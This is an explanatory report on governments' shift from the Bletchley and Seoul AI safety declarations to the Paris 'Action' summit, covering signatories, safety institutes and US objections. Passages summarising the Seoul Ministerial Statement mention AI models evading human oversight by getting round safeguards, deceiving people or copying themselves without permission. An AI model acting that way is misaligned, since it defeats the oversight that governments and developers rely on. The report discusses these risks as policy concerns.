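# Governments' retreat from AI safety declarations after the Bletchley summit

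## What had governments agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul?

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI, whether by misuse, accident or loss of human control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable AI models. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement, and within days Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

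This looked like a retreat from positions both governments had held fifteen months earlier. That has since become less clear, because both countries signed a further declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, and Britain called for a new international agreement on AI safety in November 2026. Whether "retreat" is the right word depends first on what the two governments had agreed to.

### What signing a political declaration involves

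The Bletchley and Seoul texts are joint political declarations by governments. They create no legal duty and have no enforcement or formal withdrawal procedure. Australia signed all of them, and DFAT's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* defines such a text for officials as one that embodies a political commitment but does not itself create legal rights or obligations.

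Whether a text is a declaration or a treaty depends on the intention of the governments behind it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to clarify international law, is drafting conclusions on the subject. The chair of its drafting committee set out the approach in June 2026 in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). Under this approach, a clause stating that a text is not legally binding will normally settle the matter. Without one, lawyers weigh several things together, including the circumstances in which governments adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards.

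None of the Bletchley or Seoul texts contains a clause on whether it is legally binding. American regulations presume that an agreement without one is binding, though *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) notes that clear evidence of a different intention can overturn the presumption, and that form and specificity also matter. Here the drafting is fairly conclusive evidence that the texts are not binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators who want to avoid legal obligations to use "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall", "agree" and "undertake". In the texts from both summits, governments affirmed, recognised, encouraged, resolved and looked forward, but never used "shall" or "undertake". They also made no provision for ratification, entry into force or settling disputes. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned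 society of international lawyers, concluded that declarations of this sort have no legal import unless they give rise to estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on its word once others have relied on it.

Domestic rules matter more for what happened later. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a British government must give Parliament 21 days to object. Neither requirement applies to a political declaration. UK Parliament guidance describes non-binding instruments as political rather than legal commitments, and in the United States the president can make them alone. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) records that the State Department has had to send Congress the more significant ones since October 2023, but Congress does not vote on them. Mulligan points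 out that a president can also drop such a commitment alone.

Governments choose non-binding agreements deliberately. The United States told the International Law Commission in 2025 that they offer flexibility with minimal procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Talmon (2021) observed in *Germany directs attention to questions surrounding non-legally binding international agreements* that states now use them where they would once most likely have concluded a treaty. One of Talmon's examples is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which President Trump abandoned in 2018.

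Non-binding declarations can still matter. Mulligan cites the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made non-binding commitments on borders and human rights, as an example of an agreement that had moral and political weight without legal force. Human Rights Watch (2019) made the stronger claim that political declarations set standards and shape how states behave, though it was pressing governments to negotiate one at the time. Any such weight comes from reputation and from other governments' expectations. Signing the Bletchley Declaration did not oblige any government to pass a law, spend money or sign the next summit's text. The United States and the United Kingdom did not cancel their earlier commitments by declining to sign in Paris, and both are still listed on the Bletchley Declaration.

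### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, placed the gravest dangers at the "frontier" of AI. It defined the frontier as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, plus some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. The signatories warned that people might misuse these models deliberately, or that the models might escape proper control because their behaviour fails to match what humans intended, a problem researchers call alignment. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

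That was strong language for a document that both the United States and China had signed, but it was carefully limited. The governments gave no probability or date for a catastrophe and did not mention human extinction. They also included more familiar concerns, such as bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, and called all of them critically important.

The signatories said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments encouraged companies to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not require them to be. They proposed no licence, ban or pause.

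The governments agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and build a common body of evidence about them, with the help of an international research network. Each country would also develop its own rules according to risk, along with testing tools, public-sector expertise and greater transparency from companies. The Bletchley Declaration left countries a great deal of discretion over these national policies. It allowed that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", qualified passages with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. A later government that wanted light rules for AI companies could therefore have quoted the declaration in support.

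The signatories came from every inhabited continent. Besides the United States, China, Britain and the EU, they included India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Ukraine. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The web page with the text was updated on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit ended, but the date alone does not show that any government changed its position.

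Several things people associate with Bletchley are not in the declaration. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a separate plan for governments to test new models before release, with the companies' cooperation. Ten countries signed up to it, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. All the countries present also welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be written by a group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Participants discussed bolder ideas, such as turning voluntary pledges into law or presuming a model dangerous until its maker had shown it to be safe, but left them for later summits. The Chair's Summary is a British account of the discussion, so Washington and Beijing did not necessarily accept every idea in it.

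### Why both countries built safety institutes

During the Bletchley and Seoul summits, Britain had Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and the United States had Joe Biden's Democratic administration. By the Paris summit, Keir Starmer's Labour government and Donald Trump's second administration had replaced them. Sunak's and Biden's governments had each set up a public body to examine advanced AI models, for broadly similar reasons.

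On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, Sunak argued in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, so the state first needed people who could evaluate the models. Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this purpose, and Sunak announced that it would now establish an AI Safety Institute (AISI). He also wanted testing to be independent of the industry. At the close of the summit he said that the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework", as Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. The companies' cooperation with testing was voluntary. Sunak expected binding requirements to become necessary eventually, but thought voluntary testing was the faster way to start.

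The American government set up the US AI Safety Institute in the same few days. Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department then created the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was to develop guidelines for testing models and evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. Britain had a partnership with it from the outset, and another with Singapore, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

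Both governments created their institutes by executive decision and could rename, redirect or close them the same way, so neither institute's existence depended on the Bletchley Declaration.

### What Seoul added

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts, which did not all have the same signatories. The Australian Government published them together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

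Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. Ten countries and the EU signed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so safety was already no longer the only headline goal, as it had been six months before. They also backed the creation and expansion of AI safety institutes.

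The same eleven signatories attached the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which lists steps that the institutes "may" take, among them sharing information about models, building tests jointly and monitoring safety incidents. The leaders stated a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, but the US Commerce Department launched a consortium of institutes on the first day of the summit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office as participants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2024).

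The Ministerial Statement of 22 May had far more signatories, 27 countries and the EU, and its safety passages were the most specific that governments had yet agreed. Ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on risk thresholds, which are agreed levels above which a model's risks count as severe unless someone reduces them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

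China did not sign at Seoul. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials took part in the discussions in person, but does not explain why China didn't sign. Brazil and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, were also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Ireland probably had not turned against AI safety, since it belongs to the EU, which signed. A missing signature alone is therefore not enough to show that a government changed its policy.

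### The companies' pledges

Sixteen AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the idea as setting risk thresholds beyond which companies would not release a model.

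The companies made these commitments. The leaders at Seoul "noted" them but took on no duty to enforce them, so whether a company published its framework on time does not show whether a government kept its promises.

### Beliefs, promises and dates

The government texts contain sentences of very different kinds, and it matters which kind a government is supposed to have gone back on.

| Text | Statements of belief | Promises to cooperate | Items with a date |
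|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; its developers bear a strong responsibility | Build shared evidence; develop risk-based national policies; support a research network | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity are interrelated | Support safety institutes and links between them | Meet at the summit in France |
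| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Safety is a key element of responsible innovation | Coordinate research; develop a network of institutes | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Help with weapons and evasion of oversight could pose severe risks | Share test data; write testing guidelines; support future science reports | Final science report and proposals on risk thresholds before the summit in France |

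Governments mostly signed statements of belief, not commitments they could fail to carry out. A government can stop holding a belief, or still hold it and stop saying so, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened. A government that refuses to sign a later text may have done either, or may only have disliked something else in that text.

In practice, governments can abandon their promises to cooperate, but it is seldom possible to identify when they did so. When ministers plan to share test data "as appropriate", a government that shares very little can still claim to have kept its word. Budgets, staff, joint tests and meetings are the useful evidence of whether governments are still cooperating.

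That leaves the dated items, which are few and mostly undemanding. One was to meet again, which is easy. Governments only "looked forward" to the final science report, which an independent group was writing. Only the plan for risk thresholds required governments themselves to produce something new by a known time. British ministers overstated that plan at the time. In its press release, the UK Government said countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but the signed text speaks of an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration". The plan also assigned no task to any particular country, so if no proposals arrived, it would be difficult to say which of the 28 signatories had failed to deliver.

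## How did "safety" give way to "action" at the Paris summit?

France volunteered to host a summit after Bletchley and left the word "safety" out of the title early on. On 21 May 2024, while Biden and Sunak were still in office, the leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration wrote that they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, according to the text published by the Australian Government.

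### What France wanted

President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot, a business leader with a doctorate in AI, to prepare the summit. Bouverot explained the new name in a July 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for American officials and AI experts. She said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She also thought that two summits had produced enough voluntary pledges and that a third needed concrete results. She asked what a summit about frontier models or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would mean to citizens around the world, and preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change.

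Her main project was "public interest AI", which meant helping countries without an AI industry get computing power, data and practical training. She still planned some work on safety. She called model testing "a track where we want to continue", and France would take stock of what companies and governments had already agreed.

Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that Britain, with strong American support, had helped set the tone of the global conversation at Bletchley, and that France could now change it if it first refined its own vision. Tech Policy Press reported before the summit that the change from "safety" to "action" in its name worried some people working on AI safety.

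The Paris summit was far bigger than Bletchley. Britain had capped attendance at about 100 people from some 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. India co-chaired the summit. Heads of state met on 11 February 2025, the day after a gathering of start-ups, investors, academics and civil society groups. France also planned a weekend of events on AI and the arts. The summit's themes included innovation, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. CSIS judged that the summit's size made agreement much harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment.

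That aim was plain in Macron's speech at the end of the first day. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, described AI as a revolution in the service of progress and announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign companies, which he said matched recent announcements in the United States relative to the size of the market. Much of his pitch was about electricity. France has a surplus of low-carbon nuclear power, so Macron told investors to "plug, baby, plug", in contrast to Donald Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill". He complained that Europe was usually too slow, promised simpler French and European rules, and said data centres would get the same streamlined procedures France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame.

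Macron did set limits on this, saying that AI must serve humanity and promising to protect copyright, human creativity and children. But he did not mention the misuse of frontier models or the loss of control over them. He was speaking to investors on the business day and said that leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next morning, so the speech is not a full statement of French policy. In a broader account, the foreword to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, France acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about reliable information, people's rights and access to the technology, and presented the future of AI as a question of sovereignty and humanist values.

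Safety specialists found little room for their subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had welcomed at Bletchley, took place in a back room. The organisers' view of the danger is unclear. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. But in an article dated three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among the concerns AI raises, along with jobs, the environment and concentrations of power.

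### The Paris statement and the earlier texts

The summit closed with the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The full text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) is short enough to compare point by point with the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Catastrophic harm, especially through cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; bias; loss of privacy | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Digital divides and inequality; market concentration; risks to information integrity |
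| Loss of human control | "Unintended issues of control" | Deception, getting round safeguards, self-copying without permission | Absent |
| Duties of developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "Particular responsibility"; company pledges noted | None stated; earlier voluntary commitments noted |
| Dated follow-up | Meet again in 2024 | Final science report and proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit | Four conferences to look forward to, with no safety task attached |

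The signatories of the Paris statement said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on safety. They also wanted a "global reflection" on safety, in a list that included gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. CSIS therefore slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. However, the word "frontier" does not occur in the statement, and "risks" occurs only once, in the phrase about information integrity. The signatories did not specify which serious dangers safety work should prevent, or who should do the work.

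The Paris signatories also did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which had come out about a week earlier, in time for the summit as planned. They instead reaffirmed their commitment to the independent scientific panel planned at the United Nations.

In place of the frontier passages, the governments wrote about four main subjects.

- On access, nine countries founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support shared data, computing power and training. They were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.
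- On work, the signatories backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.
- On the environment, they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. France also launched a separate Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, as UNEP reported.
- On development, they presented the whole programme as a way to speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

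Few of these subjects were new to the summits. The Bletchley signatories had written about the digital divide and the same development goals, and the ministers at Seoul had asked companies to consider their energy consumption and welcomed efforts to retrain workers. In Paris these went from minor topics to the main ones. The governments could still have kept a paragraph on weapons or loss of control, since the Seoul Ministerial Statement had covered those risks as well as energy and retraining.

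The French presidency's version of the Paris statement, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), has a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That excludes military AI, but it does not explain why the passages on weapons are missing, because the misuse ministers feared at Seoul involved commercial or publicly available models.

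### An early and nearly final draft

A working group on governance met for seven months to prepare for the Paris summit, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its job was to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed. Its remit included safety frameworks, technical standards, ethics guidelines and public policy.

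The draft that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January 2025, twelve days before the leaders met, is almost word for word the statement that governments signed. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a second version that the Council's secretariat sent to member states' delegations on 7 February, is just as close. Only one sentence differs in substance. In it, governments say that they "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, whereas in the January draft and the final text they only take note of discussions in international forums. The change might reflect a disagreement about the working group's results, but none of the three versions explains it.

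The organisers had settled nearly all the wording before delegates arrived. If American or British officials asked for changes after 30 January, the organisers made almost none of them.

### Who signed

The full list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press reports gave other totals, mostly because the list kept changing. The Élysée's first release named Estonia twice and left out Cambodia, leaving 57 countries, and listed them alongside UN bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. A French version from the same day, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), added Cambodia and removed every organisation except the two regional bodies. The Élysée said more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit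 declaration* (2025). A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed its figure of 61 to the French presidency.

Six of the 29 original Bletchley signatories are missing from the Paris list:

- Israel
- the Philippines
- Saudi Arabia
- Türkiye
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

All six had signed the Ministerial Statement at Seoul nine months earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process besides Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement. The signatory lists show only that the other four did not sign, and they may have had different reasons or no objection.

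The other 23 Bletchley signatories signed the Paris statement: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration late, also signed. DW reported that China's signature surprised some observers.

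That leaves 35 countries that had never signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own name. This figure overstates the widening, because 21 of the countries are EU members and the EU had signed at Bletchley. Those 21 are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The other 14 are Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

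Africa gained most from the change. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had been the only African signatories at Bletchley, and in Paris Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission joined them. But most developing countries were still not signatories.

### An empty text or an overdue correction?

Critics objected to the leaked draft before the summit opened. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at Britain's AISI, told Transformer that it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body with wider interests than catastrophic risk, said the summit's agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits (UKTN, *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong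 enough' says Lovelace Institute*, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, went furthest and urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Its recommendations the previous November had thanked Macron and Bouverot for their "clear focus on Action" (Future of Life Institute, 2024), but in February it complained that the statement was vague and unambitious. The Deccan Herald quoted its co-founder, Max Tegmark, describing ambiguous pledges as "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration".

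Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The statement Anthropic published covered keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced models, and the coming disruption to jobs, though people often cite the phrase as a complaint about safety. Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, and the Paris statement contained neither measure. On jobs, the proposed observatories were at least a start on the monitoring he asked for. A commitment to keeping democracies ahead would have been almost impossible to include in a text that China was also to sign.

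Other readers thought France had corrected a mistake. In *The Paris AI Summit*, an article from Oxford's AI ethics institute, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the statement "a welcome shift" away from a rhetoric of safety that had concentrated on existential threats. They preferred its attention to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and work, but subtitled the article "A Missed Opportunity for Global AI Governance". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a governance organisation, was also mixed in his assessment. He told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger international action against systemic risks.

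Membership was also at issue. Bouverot had said that AI should not be "a conversation for the happy few", and the UN Secretary-General told the summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" while most developing countries were left out, according to the United Nations. This is a fair criticism of Bletchley, which was deliberately small, because countries that build no frontier models will still feel their effects on jobs, public information and security.

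The case for a broader summit is a weaker defence of what the Paris statement left out. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines had all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so developing countries were evidently willing to endorse warnings about weapons and loss of control. Bletchley was also broader in subject than its critics suggested, since its declaration covered bias, privacy and human rights. A larger meeting does make detailed agreement harder, as CSIS noted, but while that might explain vague wording, it does not explain why a draft written before the meeting didn't mention weapons or loss of control.

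Some signatories saw no break. The Australian Government said the Paris statement "builds on the work" of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the line on information integrity, the press-freedom group's main concern, but found no concrete measures behind it. That criticism came from well outside the AI safety community and was probably the most widely shared.

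### Which came first, the new subject or the refusals?

France had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title by May 2024, before Labour won power in Britain and more than five months before Trump's election. When Bouverot set out the new priorities that July, she remarked that nobody knew how the American vote would turn out. France was therefore not adjusting its plans to suit either of the governments that later declined to sign the declaration.

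The summit's title did not determine what its statement would say, however. A day after leaders at Seoul used the words "AI Action Summit", ministers there still made the summit their target date for proposals on risk thresholds, which the Paris statement does not mention. In July Bouverot still intended to take stock of existing safety commitments. By 30 January 2025, the date on the leaked draft, the organisers had reduced that work to a clause noting that the commitments existed. Trump had taken office ten days earlier, so American pressure on the wording is possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that Washington had stipulated there should be no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

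If that report is right, France ignored two of the three demands, because the environment and the UN both feature heavily in the text. Existential risk is absent, but governments had not used the term at Bletchley or Seoul either. A demand to leave it out would not explain why the passages on biological weapons and developers' responsibility were dropped. France's own priorities, which Bouverot had described six months earlier, explain those omissions better. American influence is easier to see in the tone of the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that Paris was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities", and Macron compared his investment figures with American ones and answered one of Trump's slogans.

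The Paris document that the United States and Britain declined to sign contained little of what they had endorsed at Bletchley. The Americans reportedly disliked the language France had added, especially on inclusion, the environment and multilateral cooperation, while the British said that too little remained on governance and national security. If dropping the warnings about frontier AI counts as a retreat, France, Germany, Japan and the other governments that signed both the Bletchley and Paris documents retreated too.

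## Why did the United States decline to sign in Paris?

The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that the American government gave no immediate reason for declining to sign. Vice President JD Vance spoke to the other leaders for about fifteen minutes on 11 February and did not mention the statement. The evidence about American motives comes from Trump's first decisions on AI, the general views Vance expressed in the speech, and what unnamed people told journalists about the negotiations.

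### From the inauguration to the summit

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, along with dozens of other Biden measures. The order had required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Trump ended that requirement but left the US AI Safety Institute in place.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes its purpose, which was to "enhance America's leadership". Trump told officials to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. He wanted AI systems free from ideological bias, and named no specific danger from frontier models. He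 also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

When the Paris summit opened, the Trump administration had a position on regulation and on bias but had not yet written a policy on frontier risk. It had also inherited negotiations that began under Biden.

Vance led the delegation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed that its principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, and its senior adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, would attend. Three unnamed people told Reuters that technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute would not attend (*Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). Deccan Herald's *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* reported that the administration also scrapped plans to send officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department,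 the institute's parent agency.

The United States was chairing the international network of safety institutes at the time, as Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in his article for RUSI, so leaving its experts at home was a conspicuous choice. It suggests frontier risk was a low priority for the trip. But the administration was three weeks old, and CSIS heard rumours in Paris that Washington would soon rename the institute. The White House may not have wanted staff whose role was undecided to speak for it abroad.

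### What Vance argued

In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) announced four aims: to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to make sure workers benefited. The last aim was close to what the Paris signatories wanted from their job observatories. He also made four arguments against the approach of earlier summits, which don't correspond one to one with these aims.

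Vance began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that overregulation would prevent a new industrial revolution if it deterred people from taking risks.

The strongest version of this argument is that regulation can do harm that is hard to see. People notice when a new technology hurts someone, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier. A government that counts only the visible harms will regulate too much, especially early on, when nobody knows which uses will matter. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech on similar grounds, as a case for "permissionless innovation" over precaution. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also welcomed the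 speech, according to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in the Times.

The argument works well for risks that a society can correct after the first accidents, but it is much weaker for catastrophic ones. Vance did not discuss the weapons or loss of control that governments had warned about at Bletchley and Seoul. He came closest in a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he called dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. That comparison covers misuse but not a system that evades its user's control, which ministers at Seoul had described. Near the end, Vance conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

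One of Vance's objections was that regulation protects incumbents. He told the leaders that when a massive company asks for safety regulation, they should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. There is a good economic reason for this suspicion, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for large and small firms. An expense that is minor for a technology giant can put a start-up out of business. Vance cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said had led some smaller firms to block European users. Leading AI companies had indeed asked for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023.

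But a government can write rules that exempt small firms. Biden's reporting requirement applied to general-purpose models only if they were trained with more computing power than any known model had used when he signed the order, which was far more than a start-up could have used. A rule may also still be necessary even if a company wants it for selfish reasons.

**Vance objected most forcefully to foreign rules on American technology companies.** He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies take down content and police what he called "so-called misinformation".

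This is partly an argument about democracy. Companies often find it cheaper to run one product for the whole world than one for each market, so officials in Brussels can shape what Americans read and build, though no American voted for them. But every country, including the United States, makes rules for products sold on its own territory. Vance partly accepted this when he invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

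heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reported that Vance also sharply criticised the EU's AI Act. He did not name it. His general attack on precautionary regulation would cover the Act, which DFRLab describes as requiring risk assessments and audits before companies release advanced models. But the two laws he did single out deal with online content and privacy, and neither has much to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

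**Authoritarian states misuse AI.** The Irish Examiner reported that China's vice-premier was sitting yards away when Vance said that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. Vance also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and warned other countries that buying cheap technology from such regimes would let them into their information infrastructure. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) connected this warning with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free reasoning model had sent the chipmaker Nvidia's shares down 17% the month before.

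A defender of Vance's position could say that an unenforceable statement gives China a reputation for responsibility without requiring anything of it. On this view, controls on chips and better security at AI companies do more for safety than any summit declaration, because they affect who gets dangerous capabilities.

This part of the speech was the closest to the Bletchley Declaration because it concerned deliberate misuse, but it differed on who might misuse AI. At Seoul, ministers had worried about non-state groups and about the models themselves, and Britain had brought China to Bletchley as a partner. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in RUSI that this partnership was still possible on some subjects, even if the countries competed on everything else, because no leading country wants criminals or terrorists to use powerful models to attack its infrastructure.

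### What the delegation reportedly disliked

Several outlets reported specific American objections to the Paris text, but none attributed them to a named American official. The most direct account, a Times report copied by Storyfa, says the Trump administration opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove it, along with the phrase "taking into account international frameworks". It does not give a source for this. heise online cites Politico for the same objection to "sustainable" and "inclusive".

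Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report, cites the best-placed source, an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks. The official said that language around multilateralism had put the Americans off, but was describing another government's reasons.

| Reported objection | Wording in the Paris statement | Who reported it | What Vance said in public |
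|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and diversity | "Inclusive" AI; gender equality; linguistic diversity | Storyfa; heise online; CSIS | AI must be free from ideological bias |
| The environment | "Sustainable" AI; an observatory on AI's energy use | Storyfa; heise online; CSIS; RUSI | Allies are driving reliable power off their grids |
| Multilateral governance | "International frameworks"; coordinated governance; UN dialogue and scientific panel | Storyfa; Unique Tokens; CSIS; RUSI | International rules should foster AI, not strangle it |
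| Existential risk | None | RUSI | "Hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future |

The last column lists general opinions that Vance gave on the record, but he did not apply any of them to the statement. His public position on multilateral governance was milder than the reported objection. He said America wanted to work with everyone present and needed "international regulatory regimes" of the right kind.

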